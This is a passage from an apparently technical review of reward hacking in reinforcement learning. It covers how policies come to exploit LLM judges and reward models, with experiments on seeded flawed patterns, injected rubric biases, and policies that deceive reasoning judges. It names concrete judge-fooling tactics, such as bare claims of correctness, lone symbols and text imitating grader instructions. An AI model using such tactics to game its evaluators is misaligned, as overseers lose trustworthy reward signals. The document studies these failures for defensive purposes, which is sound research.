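This is positive only if the judge accepts the pattern more often than it accepts the policy's responses in general. The pattern that fools the judge 60% of the time gets about +0.9 per response on the hard prompts and −0.1 on the easy ones. Even with the same exposure on both, it would become more common on the hard prompts and slowly less common on the easy ones.

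*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to very hard and very easy prompts. But most of the difference between 1.9 and 0.7 comes from subtracting the average. Dr. GRPO, a variant that skips the division, would still give the accepted exploit an advantage of 0.8 on the hard prompts, more than twice the 0.35 it would give on the easy ones.

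### Seeding flaws before training

Lyu and colleagues tested whether exposure predicts which of a judge's flaws training will exploit first. Their policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, worked on math problems with whole-number answers. They used 14 patterns that earlier work had found to fool judges. Some are nearly empty, such as a lone symbol or an opening phrase with no reasoning after it. Others are claims of correctness with no work shown, or text that imitates instructions to the grader.

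The original model rarely followed any of the 14 patterns without being told to, doing so in 19 of 174,760 responses. At that rate, a judge that accepted every one would have rewarded such a response only about once every 36 steps.

They therefore raised the propensities by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with some replaced by flawed responses. They made three versions, rotating the shares among the patterns so that each pattern made up 0.3% of the examples in one version, 1.2% in another and 4.0% in the third. A judge's false-positive rate for a pattern stayed the same across the versions while the policy's propensity for it changed, so the researchers could separate the effects of the two.

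Before each run, they measured how often the judge accepted each pattern on 471 problems and how often the fine-tuned policy produced it in 4,000 responses. They recorded the resulting exposures, then trained with GRPO for 300 steps, using the judge's verdicts as the only reward. Each step had 32 prompts with eight responses each. A separate rule-based checker identified wrong answers but did not affect training.

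The 36 main runs consisted of:

- 24 runs with four judges, each on hard and easy problems and with all three versions of the policy;
- 9 runs with three further judges, on hard problems only;
- 3 control runs without seeded patterns.

The original policy solved about 17% of the hard problems and 76% of the easy ones. The researchers counted a pattern as exploited once the rate of wrong responses that fit the pattern and that the judge accepted had risen by at least five percentage points in two evaluations in a row.

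### Which flaw came first

Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 36 runs, and in every one the first pattern exploited was the one with the highest exposure.

| Predictor | First exploited pattern named, out of 12 | AUROC in the 24 runs with the first four judges |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 | 0.974 |
| False-positive rate alone | 6 | 0.937 |
| Propensity alone | 2 | 0.847 |
| Judge's overall accuracy | – | 0.379 |

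AUROC is the chance that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen exploited pattern above a randomly chosen unexploited one, so guessing scores 0.5. By this measure, the false-positive rate alone predicted exploitation nearly as well as exposure did. Many patterns hardly ever fooled a given judge, and the false-positive rate is enough to rule those out. Exposure helped most when a judge had several exploitable flaws. In five of the 12 runs, the first exploited pattern had neither the highest false-positive rate nor the highest propensity.

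The 12 runs started from only three fine-tuned policies, so they are not 12 independent confirmations of the result. The three additional judges are a better test of whether it generalizes. With the first four judges, training exploited no pattern with a starting exposure below 1.92. In eight of the nine runs with the additional judges, that threshold correctly predicted whether exploitation would occur.

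Exposure also predicted when exploitation would begin. A pattern with twice the exposure took roughly half as many steps to reach onset. For a pattern that starts with 3.1 rewards per step, the fitted curve predicts onset at about step 90, with a margin of almost a factor of two either way. The first patterns to be exploited had collected between 234 and 804 rewards by onset.

Starting frequency had a weaker effect when Prime Intellect rewarded a single word in stories about an ancient forest. A word that began in 1.6% of the stories took 18 steps to reach half of them, and a word that began in 7.8% took 11. If the time were inversely proportional to starting frequency, the second word would have taken fewer than four steps. The effect was possibly weaker because Prime Intellect timed the whole rise to 50%, during which growth compounds, while Lyu and colleagues timed only the first few percentage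 points. The learning rates also differed by a factor of 100.

Prompt difficulty mattered as much as one would expect from the advantage formula. Across the first four judges, 12 pairs of runs differed only in whether the problems were hard or easy. In seven pairs, exploitation occurred only on the hard problems, and no pair showed it only on the easy ones. Some patterns on easy problems didn't spread despite exposures as high as 9.4.

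The judges accepted 14.7% of flawed responses on both easy and hard problems, but they accepted far more of the other responses on easy ones. Early in training, the judges that could be fooled accepted 61–67% of all responses to easy problems and 19–23% of those to hard ones.

A score that multiplies propensity by expected advantage accounts for this and raised the AUROC from 0.974 to 0.993. The two sets of problems also came from somewhat different sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole contrast. However, the gap in advantage remained among problems from a single source.

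### Why accuracy was a poor guide

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found in *From Accuracy to Robustness* that a more accurate judge can be easier to exploit. They fine-tuned a small language model to check math answers, which raised both its precision and its recall, and used it as a judge together with a rule-based checker. After about 450 iterations of RL, the training reward jumped while GPT-4o's assessment of the same policy fell steeply. The policy had begun, on its own, to answer with single symbols or long stretches of gibberish. This exploitation did not appear when the original, less accurate model was the judge.

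Lyu and colleagues trained identical starting policies against the same two judges. With right and wrong answers weighted equally, the fine-tuned judge was 97.9% accurate on the policy's own answers and the original was 93.3% accurate. On hard problems, training exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in one. The fine-tuned judge accepted two of the patterns on 63% and 61% of problems, while the original accepted them on 13% and 37%. Training never exploited a third judge, xVerify, which was 98.5% accurate, barely more than the fine-tuned judge, but accepted each seeded pattern on at most 0.4% of problems.

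The accuracy test used ordinary answers from the policy. The original model produced flawed patterns at a rate of 19 in 174,760, so a random thousand of its answers would most likely contain none. A judge can therefore score well on a test that includes no examples of the kind of response that later takes over. Accuracy is also one number per judge, so it cannot rank a judge's flaws. Accuracy's AUROC of 0.379 is worse than guessing, but it comes from only four judges and isn't evidence that accurate judges are generally more exploitable.

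Theories of random error don't account for a policy learning to exploit a judge's mistakes. Rad and colleagues show that if those mistakes depend only on whether the answer is right, training still improves the policy, though more slowly, as long as the judge accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. The fine-tuned judge easily does so on ordinary answers. But its mistakes also depend on what a wrong answer looks like, so the policy can earn more reward by switching from one kind of wrong answer to another.

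*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) isolated this effect by adding errors to a perfect checker of arithmetic problems. When the checker accepted any response containing the word "python", the policy learned to write code-like text with an arbitrary number as the output. The policy's accuracy fell almost to zero, even though the checker's false-positive rate was very low at the start.

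Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, survey 58 studies of such errors and reach the same conclusion, that whether the policy can learn to trigger an error matters more than how often the error occurs. They also describe a variant of the arithmetic experiment in which a trigger worked only half the time and the policy did not exploit it. They report that the loss in accuracy tracked the trigger's starting frequency multiplied by the advantage it gave. This product closely resembles the score that corrects exposure for difficulty.

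### Two patterns at a time

In the main runs, flawed responses made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, far more than in ordinary training data. Lyu and colleagues therefore ran six more experiments with only two seeded patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. That is closer to the level in *Countdown-Code* (2026), where cheating examples made up about 1% of the fine-tuning data, which was enough for cheating to return during RL.

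They chose each pair so that one pattern had the higher propensity and the other the higher false-positive rate. Each of the three settings had two runs, and these are the first of each:

| Judge | Seeded pattern | Propensity | False-positive rate | Exposure | Onset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | claim of authority | 2.1% | 61% | 3.3 | step 60 |
| | unsupported explanation | 0.6% | 90% | 1.4 | none |
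| Qwen2.5-7B | lone symbol | 2.5% | 69% | 4.3 | step 40 |
| | opening phrase only | 0.7% | 86% | 1.5 | step 50 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | unsupported explanation | 1.4% | 90% | 3.2 | step 60 |
| | imitation system message | 1.9% | 30% | 1.4 | none |

The pattern with the higher exposure came first in all six runs. The false-positive rate alone would have predicted the wrong pattern in the first two settings, and propensity alone would have predicted the wrong one in the third. The same unsupported explanation lost in the first setting but won against the same judge in the third, because the policy produced it more than twice as often as in the first and its rival fooled the judge less.

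The researchers trained a policy only if its highest exposure was at least 1.3 times the next highest, and they dropped another pairing because exposure and propensity favored different patterns in only 55% to 66% of their resampled measurements. Exposure predicted the winning pattern in all six cases, which shows that it predicts the winner when one pattern's exposure is clearly the highest. Onset came earlier than predicted, at 62% to 73% of the expected step, because the frequency of the winning patterns rose faster than in the main runs.

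### Blocking the leading flaw

Lyu and colleagues simulated patching a known flaw by repeating four of the main runs with a rule that rejected one pattern outright. In two of the repeats, they blocked the pattern with the highest false-positive rate, which was not the one the policy had exploited first, and the policy exploited the same pattern as before. In the other two, they blocked the pattern the policy had exploited first. The policy then exploited a different one, and exploitation began only 10 and 20 steps later than in the original runs.

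The pattern with the highest exposure was the first to be exploited in three of the four runs, while the pattern with the highest false-positive rate was not the first in any of them. In the remaining run, the judge accepted the highest-exposure pattern 30% of the time and the policy's responses overall 26% of the time. The pattern earned many rewards but had almost no advantage over the policy's other responses, so it didn't become more common. The pattern that the policy exploited first in that run ranked third by exposure.

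### Later takeovers

Exposure describes the starting policy, so it gives little information about what happens after the first exploited pattern takes over. Six of the 46 runs had a second exploited pattern, and in each case the judge accepted it more often than the first.

The advantage formula explains why. In the pair with the lone symbol and the opening phrase, the judge initially accepted about 22% of all responses. It accepted both patterns much more often, and the symbol spread faster because the policy produced it almost four times as often as the phrase. Once the symbol made up most of each group, the average acceptance rate approached the symbol's own 69%, so its advantage shrank toward zero. The opening phrase, with an acceptance rate of 86%, still had a positive advantage. The phrase passed the threshold for exploitation 10 steps after the symbol in one run and 130 steps after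 it in the other, and had replaced the symbol by step 300 in both.

Another pattern can replace the dominant one only if it still appears in the policy's responses. In one run, an unsupported explanation with a false-positive rate of 90% had already disappeared from the responses, and the first pattern stayed dominant with a rate of 61%.

### Limits of the experiment

All these results come from one policy with 1.5 billion parameters, trained for 300 steps on one kind of math problem without a KL penalty. The detectors recognized only the 14 known patterns, so they would have missed a new kind of exploit, which a larger model might be more likely to produce.

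Seeding is the more serious limitation. It shows that raising a pattern's propensity can cause exploitation, but the three control runs, which were not seeded, had no exploitation, so exposure has not yet predicted exploitation that arises without seeding. Such exploitation does occur elsewhere, as in Huang and colleagues' experiment. Gupta and Joshi also describe a study in which five of ten runs against a language-model judge collapsed, mostly into empty answers. Predicting such a case from exposure would require estimating the propensity of patterns too rare to appear in a few thousand samples.

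Exposure is more useful for comparing patterns within one run than for comparing different runs. In 325 coding runs, Deng and colleagues found that a policy that cheated more often at the start could take longer to reach the point where half its responses were cheating. Generating more responses per prompt could make the policy reach that point sooner, which fits the role of $N$ in exposure. Ordering the problems from easy to hard also tended to make it happen earlier, possibly because correct answers had become rare by the time the policy reached the hard problems. The timing also varied by chance. When Deng and colleagues used five runs to predict the typical onset in five more runs with identical settings, the prediction was off by 24% on average.

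Some errors earn rewards throughout training without spreading. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained small models on programming problems with about three tests each, few enough that some wrong programs passed. In the first quarter of the main model's training runs, 14.5% of rewarded programs failed a much larger set of tests, compared with 15.2% in the last quarter. An audit confirmed that about half of these failures were bugs. When a correct and an incorrect program for the same problem both passed, they earned the same reward, so the reward did not favor the incorrect one. Training also did not settle on one wrong program. The 55 confirmed wrong programs in the largest recurring category were all different.

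## Which errors the search can reach from its starting policy

People often describe reward hacking as a policy moving toward responses that the judge wrongly scores highly. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) hypothesizes a version of this, in which a score compresses many aspects of quality into one number, so some poor responses score as well as good ones. Under this hypothesis, optimization then pushes the policy toward the poor responses because they are an easier way to earn a high score.

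This description combines two claims that need different evidence. The first, amplification, is that RL makes errors more common if the policy already samples them. The second, discovery, is that RL reaches errors the starting policy practically never samples, through intermediate responses that each earn more reward than the last. If RL only amplifies errors, developers can learn which ones might become more common by sampling the starting policy, but if it also discovers them, an error that never appears in those samples can still come to dominate the policy's responses later.

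### How a policy could reach a response it never sampled

A language model gives almost every possible response some tiny probability, so a "new" response can only mean one too rare to turn up during the run. Suppose a judge mis-scores responses that combine three unusual features, and each feature appears independently in one response in a thousand, so all three appear together in one in a billion. A run of 300 steps with 256 responses per step generates 76,800 responses. If the policy never changed, the chance of seeing the combination during the run would be about one in 13,000.

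Suppose the judge also slightly overrates responses with only the first feature, and overrates those with the first two a little more. A response with the first feature turns up about once every four steps. If training reinforces it until nearly every response has it, responses with the first two features go from one in a million to one in a thousand. Training can then reinforce the second feature, and after that the third, in the same way. Each feature appears in about one in a thousand responses when training starts to reinforce it, so training never has to find a one-in-a-billion response.

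Online RL can build up a combination of features step by step only if the reward rises along the way. If the judge overrates only responses with the complete combination, those with one or two of the features have no advantage over the rest and don't become more common. Whether RL finds the error therefore depends on how the judge scores partial combinations as well as on the amount of sampling. Best-of-n can't build up the combination in either case, because its policy doesn't change between samples.

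When a judge overrates length, it rewards each small step toward longer answers. Training reinforces the longest of the current answers, the average length grows, and the next batch includes lengths that the starting policy hardly ever produced. The lengthening in Lanchantin and colleagues' online runs fits this description. A stronger claim is that RL can reach a different kind of response this way, rather than just more of something the policy already varies, such as length.

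Amplification has direct experimental support. When Lyu and colleagues changed how often the starting policy produced each flaw, they changed which one training exploited first. To get equally direct evidence for discovery, researchers would have to follow a policy through training and show that each intermediate form was rare until the previous one had spread, and that each earned more reward than the one before.

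### Injected biases that training found and missed

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) introduces CHERRL, a test environment in which researchers choose the judge's error. One language model scores each response from 0 to 1 against a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. A second adds 0.5 if the response has a particular irrelevant feature. The policy trains on the sum. The researchers record the two parts separately, so they can see when the bonus rises while the rubric score stalls or falls.

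They used four features: certain words, a warm or polite closing, praise for the response itself, and a fixed three-part structure. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on two sets of prompts, VerInstruct (instruction following) and HealthBench (medical questions). This gave eight settings, each with one injected bias. They defined the start of hacking as the step when the bonus and the share of high-scoring responses with the feature had each passed a threshold. They tried 12 combinations of thresholds and used the most common result.

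| Prompts | Feature that earned the bonus | Odds ratio | Onset |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | polite closing | 1.02 | step 68 |
| HealthBench | certain words | 0.91 | step 91 |
| VerInstruct | certain words | 1.09 | step 116 |
| VerInstruct | three-part structure | 0.86 | step 301 |
| HealthBench | self-praise | 0.57 | step 460 |
| VerInstruct | self-praise | 0.53 | step 478 |
| VerInstruct | polite closing | – | never |
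| HealthBench | three-part structure | – | never |

Training exploited six of the eight biases and never found the other two, even though each offered a bonus worth half the full range of the rubric score. It exploited the bias toward polite closings sooner than any other on medical questions, but not at all on instruction-following prompts. The starting model, the judges and the bonus were the same in both runs, so the prompts must have made the difference.

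Wang and colleagues suggest that the two missed features were too rare on those prompts for training to find in time. An explanation based on exposure would predict the same thing, but they are guessing that the features were rare, not reporting a measurement.

A model may also be able to produce a feature on request without producing it unprompted. When the researchers asked Qwen3-4B for each feature directly, it succeeded in 100% of trials for the words, 99% for the polite closing, 95% for self-praise and 66% for the three-part structure. Training still took more than 450 steps to exploit self-praise on either set of prompts. The three-part structure, which had the lowest success rate, spread slowly once it had appeared. Its share among high-scoring responses took about 140 steps to grow from 20% to 30%, whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0.

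The researchers explain the differences in onset by the odds ratio in the table, which compares how often good and poor responses had the feature during the first 60 steps, before any hacking. A ratio above 1 means that good responses had the feature more often, so training reinforces it along with the good answers that contain it. A feature with a low ratio tends to come with a worse rubric score, which offsets part of the bonus. Within each set of prompts, features with lower ratios did have later onsets.

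Each set has only three points, and runs with other bonus sizes weaken the evidence for the relationship. Wang and colleagues say it holds at every size they tried. But with a bonus of 0.3, the words on HealthBench had a lower odds ratio than the structure on VerInstruct (0.79 against 0.88) but an earlier onset (step 133 against step 316). The same reversal occurred with a bonus of 1.0. These comparisons cross two sets of prompts, so they don't rule out a relationship within each set, but they show that the odds ratio alone isn't enough to predict onset.

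Training began exploiting a bias earlier when the bonus was larger. For the words on HealthBench, onset came at step 133 with a bonus of 0.3, step 91 with 0.5 and step 70 with 1.0. Self-praise was the last bias that training exploited on both sets of prompts, yet it did the most damage. On an outside test of instruction following, the original model scored 31.7, the policy trained without any injected bias 33.3 and the self-praising policy 23.7. On HealthBench, their scores were 42.8, 47.4 and 36.1, respectively.

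All of this evidence is about amplification. The judge gives its bonus only for the complete three-part structure, so a partial structure earns nothing extra and training has no series of small rewards to follow. CHERRL shows that a judge can have a large, constant error that an online run never exploits. It does not show whether the policy would have learned to exploit the error if partial structures had earned part of the bonus.

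### Responses that also fool other judges

The most suggestive evidence for discovery comes from *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which compared judges that reason in writing before giving a score with judges that give the score immediately. As in Gao and colleagues' experiments, the scores of a larger model, here gpt-oss-120b, stood in for true quality. This "gold" judge scored about 164,000 responses from 0 to 9, and the researchers trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce those scores. They trained the reasoning judges first to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning and then with RL. They trained the non-reasoning judges only on the scores.

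The researchers then trained three policies, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, against the smaller judges for up to 1,200 steps of GRPO. They left out the KL penalty because it had not improved results, and in a separate test, adding it did not stop the hacking.

Most policies trained against non-reasoning judges eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from their training judge, while their scores from the gold judge fell. With larger training judges, the gold scores peaked higher and fell later, but they still fell with the largest, which had 14 billion parameters. Policies trained against reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters also got close to the maximum from their training judge, but their gold scores rose too, slowly until somewhere between steps 700 and 1,000 and then much faster.

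| Judge used in training | Agreement with gold judge | Gold scores by the end |
|---|---|---|
| Non-reasoning, 14B | 87.8 | fell |
| Non-reasoning, 14B, with the gold judge's rubrics | 89.7 | fell |
| Reasoning, 4B, imitation then RL | 85.9 | rose |
| Reasoning, 8B, imitation then RL | 89.3 | rose |
| Reasoning, 4B, RL only | 85.1 | fell |
| Reasoning, 8B, RL only | 86.0 | fell |

Perfect agreement would be 100. As in the experiments with math judges, agreement on ordinary responses poorly predicted what happened in training. The two 4B reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge almost equally well, but only the one that had imitated the gold judge's reasoning led to rising gold scores. Reasoning was not enough by itself, since the two RL-only judges also reason. Going through both training stages was not always enough either, because a 1.7B judge that had done so still led to falling gold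 scores.

Liu and colleagues inspected more than 100 outputs from the Llama policy trained with the 4B reasoning judge. All of them used the same strategy, which earned a high score by deceiving the judge and did not do what the user had asked. The rising scores are therefore not good evidence that reasoning judges succeeded.

The distinction between fitting error and judge error explains why the two kinds of judge gave very different curves. The non-reasoning judges had fitting errors that the gold judge didn't share, so exploiting them lowered the gold score. The reasoning judges apparently matched the gold judge closely enough to reproduce its errors too. The policy could then exploit one of those errors, and the gold score, which was meant to measure true quality, rose as the answers became useless. In an experiment of this design, the gold score can expose fitting error but not an error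 that the gold judge shares.

The same policy also fooled a judge that wasn't used in its training. On Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark of open-ended requests, GPT-4.1 compares pairs of answers instead of scoring them one at a time. It preferred the Llama policy's creative writing to Gemini 2.0 Flash's in about 90% of comparisons, which placed this 8-billion-parameter model above Gemini 2.5. The policy scored only 39% on the benchmark's harder general prompts. A second Llama policy, trained with a reasoning judge that also compared pairs, reached 91% on creative writing and 86% on the harder prompts, close to OpenAI's much stronger o3.

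A policy can therefore exploit a judge it has never queried if that judge shares an error with one it has queried. GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b both date from 2025, so the exact strategies may not work on current judges. But any evaluation that replaces the training judge with another language model has this weakness in principle.

On Arena-Hard-V2, the policies trained from Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B did worse than the Llama policy trained with the same kind of judge. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the difference between the starting models.

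Liu and colleagues interpret the late acceleration as a sign that the policies had found an effective strategy "after sufficient exploration", which would mean that training discovered the strategy rather than amplified it. The reward could have helped, because it was an average of the possible scores from 0 to 9, weighted by the probability that the judge gave to each, rather than a single whole number. A response that shifted a little probability from lower scores to a 7 earned slightly more, so partial versions of the strategy could have led to the complete one.

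Amplification of an initially rare pattern would also produce late acceleration, because growth depends on how common the pattern already is. Each step used at least 1,024 responses, for a total of more than 700,000 by step 700. A complete strategy with a starting probability of one in 100,000 would have appeared about seven times by then even if it had never become more common. Distinguishing amplification from discovery would require a record of how the responses changed over those 700 steps. Discovery seems likely for a strategy this elaborate, but the curves alone don't establish it.

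### Whether fixing one error ends the search

Developers may struggle to fix a judge's errors even if a policy can reach only a few of them. When Lyu and colleagues blocked the pattern that training had exploited first, another took over within 20 additional steps. Liu and colleagues had seen deceptive responses in preliminary runs and added a rule and other safeguards to the judge's prompt before the main experiment, but the later policies got past them. Further changes aimed at the specific strategy did not enable the gold judge to detect it.

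In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) study cases in which successfully removing one bias from a reward makes the policy exploit another bias correlated with it. They call this reward bias substitution.

In their main experiment, they trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO against an 8-billion-parameter reward model. They subtracted a penalty for each token to counter the usual preference for long answers. They ran four random seeds each with no penalty, a moderate one and a stronger one.

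| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence the policy stated | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separated right from wrong answers (AUROC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, open-ended factual questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended. It also made the policy more confident and less accurate on open-ended questions, while accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change. RL without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty caused the shift. Sycophancy did not change significantly.

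Lamparth and colleagues explain this by noting that hedging adds length and that reward models tend to score its absence as confidence. But a length penalty would favor cutting hedges even if the reward model gave no credit for confidence, and the experiment does not separate these causes. It does show that a fix can make a policy worse in a way that measuring length would not reveal.

The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty shows where the side effect comes from. Take a single prompt, and suppose that length and confidence are normally distributed under the reference policy and that the score is a weighted sum of the two. If the weight on length is $g_{\text{len}}$, removing it changes the average confidence of the optimized policy by

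$$\Delta_{\text{conf}}=-\frac{g_{\text{len}}}{\beta}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(\text{length},\text{confidence})$$

If the reference policy's longer answers tend to be less confident, the covariance between length and confidence is negative, and removing the reward for length raises confidence. If both features are measured in standard deviations, their correlation is −0.3 and $g_{\text{len}}=\beta$, confidence rises by 0.3 standard deviations. If length and confidence are uncorrelated under the reference policy, removing the same reward has no effect on confidence.

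Lamparth and colleagues prove a more general result by keeping the reward model, the fix, true quality and the test data the same and varying only the reference policy. With one reference policy, the fix works. With another, it improves quality but also changes a second bias. With a third, it causes substitution, and with a fourth, it lowers quality without substitution. A test on a fixed set of responses can't distinguish these outcomes, even if it measures true quality perfectly, because its results are the same in all four cases. Evaluators have to optimize a policy against the repaired reward and examine its responses, including for biases other than the one they repaired.

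Substitution doesn't require adaptive queries. In a second experiment, Lamparth and colleagues used best-of-n sampling to test two published corrections for length bias on five reward models. One correction cut the average correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across a pooled set of responses. But best-of-n selects among responses to the same prompt, and in that comparison four of the five models now preferred shorter answers, three of them more strongly than they had preferred longer ones before. With one reward model, accuracy on math problems fell by 3.6 points. Their theory also covers DPO, but these experiments used only GRPO and best-of-n.

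The other correction still improved quality for four of the five reward models. Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 published methods for removing biases. Twelve reportedly improved the optimized policy's results, but no evaluation covered enough other biases to show that the method had removed one without increasing another.

### Whether a more conservative start helps

The starting policy affects which errors training exploits, so developers might try to choose a safer one. Many pipelines run DPO before online RL. A higher $\beta$ in DPO keeps the policy closer to the reference, and one might expect a policy that has drifted less to exploit a reward model less.

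In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report the opposite. They trained Qwen3-14B with DPO at three values of $\beta$ on a public set of preference pairs, then trained each version online on grade-school math problems. The proxy reward was the average score of three small reward models trained on the same kind of pairs. They measured true quality as the share of correct answers. Their measure of damage adds up how far the proxy score exceeded accuracy, with each taken relative to its starting value.

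| $\beta$ in DPO | Damage during online training | Disagreement among reward models | Distance from their training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.310 | 31.1 | 1.80 | about 0.175 |
| 1.000 | 43.0 | 2.03 | – |
| 2.379 | 145.8 | 2.09 | about 0.163 |

The paper contradicts itself about the mechanism. Its introduction and conclusion say that a higher $\beta$ pushes responses away from the reward models' training data, into regions where their scores are unreliable, but its abstract says the responses stay close to that data. The measurements support the abstract, since responses were closer to the training data at the highest $\beta$ than at the lowest. In the shorter abstract on the conference website, Sahoo and colleagues mention only a narrow region in which the reward models disagree more.

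The claim that a higher $\beta$ makes the policy less varied has a similar problem. The proof in the paper's appendix gives the opposite result, that variety increases with $\beta$. In the experiment, the three policies had nearly identical token-level entropy (a measure of how varied their word choices are), at 0.81 to 0.82.

The main result is also weaker than it looks. The paper reports a steady rise across three points as statistically significant, but three numbers in random order would rise steadily one time in six. Sahoo and colleagues derive an "optimal" $\beta$ of about 1.08 from a fitted curve, though they acknowledge that three points cannot confirm it. The penalty in the online stage also grew stronger as $\beta$ increased, so the runs differed in more than their starting policies.

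The damage measure may not be comparable across the runs. In the run with the lowest $\beta$, the gap between relative score and relative accuracy reached about minus three million. A gap that large suggests that measured accuracy started at zero. The formula divides by the starting value plus about 0.0000001, so a later accuracy of around 36% would then produce a gap of that size. Because the damage measure counts negative gaps as zero, this run would have shown no damage at any step where it got even one answer right. Its low total could come from that division, regardless of how much it exploited the reward models.

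The experiment therefore gives little reason to believe that conservative DPO makes later hacking worse, but it doesn't show that it helps. A better test would use the same online penalty for every starting policy, repeat each run with several seeds and report accuracy directly.

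## What fixed labeled pairs pass on of a judge's bias

The only judge errors that offline training learns from are those already in its pairs. If the judge only labels pairs that someone else has chosen, replacing the judge can change the labels but not the prompts, the responses, the loss or the random seed. Two judges that give the same labels on those pairs therefore produce the same trained policy, however much they disagree about other responses.

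A judge's bias can also leave no trace in pairs that do include the feature it favors. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, write such a bias as an extra term in the Bradley-Terry model. With $u$ for true quality, $b$ for the strength of the bias, and $\delta$ equal to 1 for a response that has the favored feature and 0 for one that lacks it, the model becomes

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(u(x,y_1)-u(x,y_2)+b\,[\delta(y_1)-\delta(y_2)]\big)$$

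If both responses use bold text, or neither does, the last term is zero and a bias toward bold text cannot affect the label. If only one does, the bias changes the odds of each label but often not the label itself. With $b=1$, a plain response that leads by 3 in quality still beats a bold one 88% of the time, compared with 95% under an unbiased judge.

A judge's bias therefore reaches an offline run only through pairs in which one response has the favored feature, the other lacks it, and the bias changed the label. This limits the information about the bias that the run receives, but not how strongly those labels affect the policy.

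### A flaw too rare for the pairs

The claim is most reassuring for flaws that the starting model rarely produces. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, the starting model produced the 14 flawed patterns in only 19 of 174,760 responses. If developers sampled 20,000 responses from that model and made them into 10,000 pairs, they should expect about two flawed responses across all 14 patterns, with an 11% chance of none. If the judge wrongly preferred such a response 60% of the time, about one label in the dataset would be wrong for this reason.

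Training cannot add to that number. *Direct Preference Optimization* gives the gradient of the DPO loss as

$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_l)-\hat r(x,y_w)\big)\big(\nabla\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The sigmoid is the pair's weight. At the start, the policy equals the reference, so both implicit rewards are zero and every pair has a weight of 0.5. The weight falls to 0.12 when the winner's implicit reward leads by 2, and to 0.02 when it leads by 4. If the loser has the higher implicit reward, the weight rises above 0.5 but never above 1, so the mislabeled pair's weight can at most double from its starting value. Its share of the total can grow somewhat if training fits the other pairs first. If their weights fell to 0.12 while its weight stayed at 0.5, its share would rise from 0.01% to 0.04%.

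In online RL, by contrast, the same pattern could spread from one response in 9,000 to nearly all of them, because each new example would receive its own reward.

The shrinking weight takes effect late, which limits its protection. With $\beta=0.1$, a lead of 2 means that training has already multiplied the winner's odds against the loser by $e^{20}$, or nearly 500 million. For responses of 200 tokens, this takes a change of only 0.1 per token in the difference between their log-probabilities. One pair can thus have a large effect on its own two responses, but it can't generate more pairs like itself.

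*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) notes that if the comparisons include no high-reward responses, the DPO objective contains no explicit gradient signal to make them more likely. The same applies to responses that the judge would overrate but never saw, though training can still change their probabilities indirectly.

### A taste for bold text

A common bias, however, can show up in many of the pairs. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) counted formatting in several preference datasets. In about 170,000 comparisons judged by GPT-4, 43% of the winners and 17% of the losers used bold text. If the two responses in a pair used bold text independently, about 4,500 of every 10,000 pairs would have it in only one response, and that response would win 79% of the time.

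Those counts don't prove a bias, since better models may also use more bold text. Ferrara and colleagues prove that labels alone can't distinguish a truly valuable feature from one that every annotator overrates by the same amount, because the labels are equally likely in both cases. Zhang and colleagues therefore took responses with a given format and removed only that format. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the bold version in 89.5% of 200 such comparisons, with ties counted as half, and ArmoRM, a popular reward model, did so in 98%.

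They then tested how few pairs can create such a bias. They removed every example with bold text or lists from a preference dataset, added back a small number of matched pairs in which the formatted version always won, and trained a reward model on the result.

| Share of matched pairs added | Preference for bold text | Preference for lists |
|---|---|---|
| none | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
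| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The 0.70% amounts to at most about 500 pairs. Matched pairs are unusually effective because only the format can explain the label, and a model would learn the same bias less efficiently from ordinary pairs. Still, the experiment shows that a small share of the data can be enough to pass on a bias. Two flawed responses in 10,000 pairs would be 0.02%, one-seventh of the smallest share tested.

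### The same biased reward model, offline and online

The same study includes one of the most direct comparisons of offline and online training. Zhang and colleagues used a reward model trained on both kinds of matched pairs. It preferred bold text 83% of the time and lists 80% of the time. The starting policy was a version of Llama-3-8B that seldom used bold text. For offline DPO, this model wrote five responses to each of about 60,000 prompts, and the highest- and lowest-scored responses to each prompt formed a pair. Iterative DPO used the same prompts in three batches of 20,000, with the latest policy writing the responses for each batch. Both methods queried the reward model the same number of times. Zhang and colleagues also ran PPO.

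| Training | Responses with bold text | Responses with lists |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.4% | 27.0% |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% |
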